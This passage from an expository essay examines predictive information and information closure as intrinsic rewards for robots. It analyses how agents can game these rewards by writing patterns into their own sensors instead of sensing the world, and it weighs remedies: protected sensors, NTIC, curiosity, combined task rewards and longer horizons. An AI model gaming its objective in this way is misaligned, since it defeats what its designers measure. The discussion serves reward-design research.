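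Their example of the difference is a passive observer with a sensor that reads 0 or 1. In one state of the world, the readings are random for ever. In another, the first reading is random, then the world moves with equal probability to a state where the sensor must read 0 or a state where it must read 1, and after that the readings are random again. Both starting states give the observer a series of fair coin tosses, so it can't tell them apart. Someone who knows how the world works can, because only the second leads to a state that fixes the reading in advance.

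Ay and Löhr also prove that, under certain technical conditions, there is a model of the world that uses only the distinctions available to the agent and still gives the right probabilities for the agent's sensor readings. An agent with such a model would predict those readings as well as possible from its position, but could still be wrong about everything that doesn't affect its sensors.

The line between body and environment can be a difference of this kind. Instead of holding up cards like the first robot, a second robot might stand in front of a screen and request any of four colours. If the screen is as reliable as the hand and neither robot has other commands, both get the same readings from the same commands, and one model fits both. A robot that could also drive away could tell the screen from a hand, because only the hand would stay in view, but a screen strapped to its front would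 stay in view too. The robot can learn how a source of colours behaves, but it can only guess from that whether the source is part of its body.

*Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* quotes a rule from reinforcement learning that the environment is everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, and considers it consistent with treating body and surroundings as one world. Applied strictly, the rule would make a perfectly controllable hand part of the agent, along with the write wire. That would at least identify the two loops that cause trouble here, but it would also exclude from the environment a lamp across the room that always responded to its switch.

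An agent can have an *Umwelt* without being in contact with it. Ay and Löhr's definition covers every sequence of commands the agent could send, including those its policy never uses. If someone repaints a wall, the change is part of the writing robot's *Umwelt* because a turn command would reveal it, even if the robot never turns again.

### Protecting the sensors

A more direct remedy is to give the agent a sensor that its commands can't overwrite. The robot in the earlier example had two binary channels, and it stopped observing a door because writing to both channels raised its one-step PI from 1.53 to 2 bits. If the door channel is protected, the robot can get at most 1.53 bits. It then has a reason not to cover the door sensor, since a constant reading would lose the door's 0.53 bits. But it still has no reason to do anything about the door, and if it could hold a card that alternated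 between two colours in front of the protected sensor, its PI would rise.

Where the designer can't separate the two sources, it may help to fix how often each one sets the reading. Suppose the robot in the coloured room sends both a turn command and a write command at every step, and a random switch that it can't influence decides which one sets the reading. Some readings then still come from the wall, and the reading is easiest to predict when both commands would produce the same colour, so the best policy keeps the robot turning.

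| Fixed share of readings from the link | One-step PI | NTIC | Information flow from wall to reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 bits | 1.50 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 25% | 1.60 bits | 1.50 bits | 1.01 bits |
| 50% | 1.71 bits | 1.51 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 90% | 1.92 bits | 1.50 bits | 0.02 bits |

When the robot could choose the share itself, a quarter of write commands was enough to cut NTIC, the measure of non-trivial information closure, to 0.80 bits. With a fixed share, NTIC stays at about 1.50 bits, but largely because the robot turns to match what it writes. The last column shows how much a reading would reveal about the wall if someone had just turned the robot to a random wall. This amount falls almost to zero as the link's share rises, so a fixed share keeps the robot in contact with its environment only if the designer makes it small.

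Even if a designer fixes how strongly commands affect a sensor, the agent can increase their share of the sensor's variance by making them larger. Suppose a sensor always adds half of the last command to an environmental input with a variance of 1. If the commands also have a variance of 1, they contribute 20% of the variance of the readings. If the agent makes its commands ten times as large, they contribute 96%. The robot builder's motor-current sensor has the same weakness, because the robot controls how often its motors start even though the wiring is fixed. A designer would also have to limit the size of the commands or subtract their expected effect from the readings.

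### Maximising information closure

PI doesn't depend on where readings come from, so the agent could instead maximise NTIC, which counts only predictability that the environment's state accounts for. In the coloured room, this reverses the incentive, because even an occasional write command lowers the score.

Jost considered information closure in his 2016 comparison of goals, but objected that an agent has no direct access to the state of its environment and would have to estimate it from its sensors. A robot that wrote a cycle into its own sensor would then get the full 2 bits, as in the earlier example.

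A designer who trains agents in simulation does have access. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, evolved simulated agents with small digital brains and multiplied each agent's performance by some measure of how its brain was built or processed information. One of the measures was

R = I(E;M|S),

where M is the state of the brain apart from its sensors. R is the information that the brain holds about the environment beyond what its sensors currently show, or what it knows "with its eyes closed". Schossau and colleagues note that no agent could measure R from the inside. They could use it because they ran the simulation and could look up E.

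NTIC could be used in the same way. R would not reliably prevent decoupling, because it is zero both for a robot that relies only on its own counter and for a robot without memory that watches the disc through a camera. With either measure, the agent would stop receiving the signal once it left the simulator, so the remedy would protect only what it had already learned. A designer could keep the signal going by having a second camera watch the room from out of the robot's reach, but would then have to instrument every room the robot entered.

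Jost's own proposal does not need E. His agent fits a model to its sensory data and acts to improve the model. Similar goals already exist. *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2016) mentions a curiosity reward that encourages an agent to go where it can learn something about the world.

Such an agent should soon stop repeating its own cycle. With the counting model that the wheeled robots used, the first reading after a new write command carries 2 bits of surprise. A second identical result carries 0.68 bits, a third carries 0.42, and after a hundred repeats the surprise is about 0.01 bits. Once the model is accurate, repeating the cycle can't improve it, so the agent has to look elsewhere.

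The robot would also run out of things to learn from the room's four walls, though more slowly, since it must learn how often something knocks it. Jost's goal favours the environment over the link only if there is more to learn from the environment. That seems likely for a small controller in a large and changing world. But improving a model of the link counts for as much as improving a model of the room, so a controller that could keep inventing new patterns to learn might still choose the link.

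### Adding an external reward

An external reward can give the agent an incentive to interact with the world. In 2013, Zahedi and colleagues trained simulated machines on three tasks, adding predictive information (PI), multiplied by a constant, to the task reward as a bonus. They expressed the bonus's weight as its largest possible value, as a percentage of the largest possible task reward. The learning method made random changes to the controller's parameters, in opposite directions, and moved towards whichever version received more reward.

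The first task was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. The controller received no reward unless the pole was within 5 degrees of upright, and received more the closer the cart was to the centre. Zahedi and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, with 10,000 rounds of learning per run. For the controller they discuss in detail, every bonus from 1.25% to 5% sped up learning for about the first 4,000 rounds. After that, controllers without a bonus did better than those with the 5% bonus, and by about round 5,000 they matched or slightly outperformed those with the 2.5% and 3.75% bonuses. Only controllers with the 1.25% bonus stayed ahead of those without one, and the differences were not significant.

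PI made no noticeable difference on the second task, in which a six-legged robot learned to walk away from its starting point on flat ground. Zahedi and colleagues had chosen a controller and a reward that already worked well without PI.

In the third and hardest task, another six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled trap and earned a reward only for distance covered outside it. Its controller had 156 adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of the body. The table gives the average number of learning rounds robots needed to end up 5 metres beyond the trap.

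| Height of the walls | Without PI | With a 1% PI bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The advantage was larger on harder tasks, but in the long run the robots with the bonus did no better than those without it, and sometimes did worse. A bonus for only the entropy of the readings, not their predictability, gave a similar speed-up. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from moving in varied ways until the robot found the reward by chance. Zahedi and colleagues think, however, that PI also helped the trapped robot find regularities it could use, a benefit the pole didn't offer because it was already regular.

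None of these machines had an internal link, but we can work out the effect of one from how the rewards combine. Suppose a link let an agent raise its PI from half the maximum to the maximum. With a 1% weight on PI, the agent would gain 0.5% of the largest possible task reward, so decoupling would increase its total reward only if it lost less task reward than that. An agent doing well at a task that needs its sensors would lose more.

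The trapped robot, by contrast, earns no task reward until it gets out, so it could write to its sensors without losing any task reward and collect the whole bonus without moving. Summing the two rewards therefore does least to prevent decoupling in the early stage, when PI helped most.

### Multiplying the two rewards

Multiplication removes the prize for doing only one of the two things. Montúfar and colleagues used a reward of the form

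r = (speed)^ξ · (PI)^(1−ξ),

where ξ is the weight of the task, and they squared the result to favour high values. Their robot, Svenja, was a simulated six-legged machine modelled on an ant, with legs of different lengths and weights. Its 18 motorised joints gave the controller 24 separate movements to control, because one joint in each leg could turn in two directions. They trained 30 copies at each of five weights, for about three million controller steps each, and disturbed the commands from time to time to make the learned gaits more robust.

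Robots trained with ξ = 0.75, which gives PI a weight of 25%, had the highest mean, median and maximum speed. Equal weights also worked but took longer, and robots trained mostly or entirely on PI never walked fast. When speed was the only goal, some robots did well, but more than half made no significant progress. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that multiplying by PI smooths out local optima, the mediocre gaits that no small change can improve, while preserving the best ones. Speed and PI had a correlation of 0.79 in their data.

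Multiplying the rewards may not be what improved the results in the 2016 study, although adding them had given disappointing results three years earlier. In the supplement to the 2016 study, Montúfar and colleagues report similar improvements with a weighted sum. The two studies also used different robots, controllers and learning methods, any of which could explain the better result.

Multiplying by PI doesn't always help, either. Schossau and colleagues also tried this, and Montúfar and colleagues describe those results for PI as sobering, with no substantial benefit over optimising the task alone. They suggest the simpler simulated world and the use of evolution instead of gradients as possible explanations. Memory may matter as well. Svenja's controller responded only to its current readings, whereas Schossau and colleagues' two tasks, catching small falling blocks while avoiding large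 ones and generating random-looking numbers, both require memory. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) describes PI as a good proxy for fitness when an agent navigates by its sensors alone, but finds that measures of integrated information track fitness better when memory also influences decisions.

The product discourages decoupling better than the sum does. Under the product, a robot that stood still and wrote to its sensors would score zero because its speed would be zero. It could still decouple while walking, by writing a steady rhythm into its sensors and moving its legs in time. If this doubled its PI, then at ξ = 0.75 it would score higher as long as it kept more than 79% of its speed. At equal weights it would need to keep only more than half. Walking to a rhythm without sensing the ground might be good enough on flat ground, but on rough ground the robot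 would probably fall. The protection therefore depends on how much the task requires sensing, which can be very little. In the number-generating task, the agents' only input was a bit that switched back and forth to mark time.

Both research groups also suggest reducing the weight of PI as learning goes on. The reward for decoupling would then shrink just as the agent was earning a task reward that it would lose by decoupling. Zahedi and colleagues at first avoided this because a drive that fades conflicts with the aim of open-ended learning.

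### Looking further ahead

The last remedy keeps PI as the only goal but computes it over more readings, so that a controller with limited memory can no longer reach the maximum alone. But the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of readings covered. For Svenja, Montúfar and colleagues reduced each joint sensor to one bit and estimated its one-step PI from the last 100 readings. Two consecutive bits have four combinations, which gives about 25 observations of each. The table shows what it would take to keep that many observations of each combination over longer stretches, at Svenja's ten readings per second.

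| Readings counted on each side | Combinations | Readings needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 16 | 400 | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 1,024 | 25,600 | 43 minutes |
| 11 | 4.2 million | 105 million | 121 days |

With a one-bit sensor and a 16-state controller, predictive information must be measured over at least five readings on each side of the present before the environment's memory can add to what the controller could produce by itself. With a 1,024-state controller, the minimum is eleven readings on each side. Svenja's policy changed every ten seconds, so an estimate that took 43 minutes would mix the effects of 256 different policies.

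Montúfar and colleagues were interested in longer sequences and believed their method had removed the obstacles confining such work to simple bodies. They also point out that mutual information is easier to estimate than the full table of probabilities, because the error depends on how many sensor states actually occur. A robot that moves regularly would therefore need less data than the size of the table implies, and so would a robot that writes a short cycle into its own sensor.

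Averaging PI over separate sensors gives the agent another way to decouple. Montúfar and colleagues did this to save data, because all 24 joint sensors together have 2²⁴ possible readings, even at one bit each, and about 280 trillion possible pairs of readings. But a controller with only two states could write the same alternating 0 and 1 into every sensor. The average PI would then be 1 bit, the maximum, while the PI measured jointly would be 1 bit out of a possible 24. Zahedi and colleagues used randomly chosen pairs of sensors, also to save data, which would leave the agent a similar way to decouple. They considered estimating PI from a model of the robot's body instead, but rejected this because they valued PI as a way to take account of the body without modelling it.

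Even with unlimited data, a longer horizon rewards the agent for using any memory outside its controller, whether in the environment or on its own body. In the earlier example, five doors that stayed as the robot left them raised its limit from 4 bits to 9, and five flaps on the robot's own casing would do the same.
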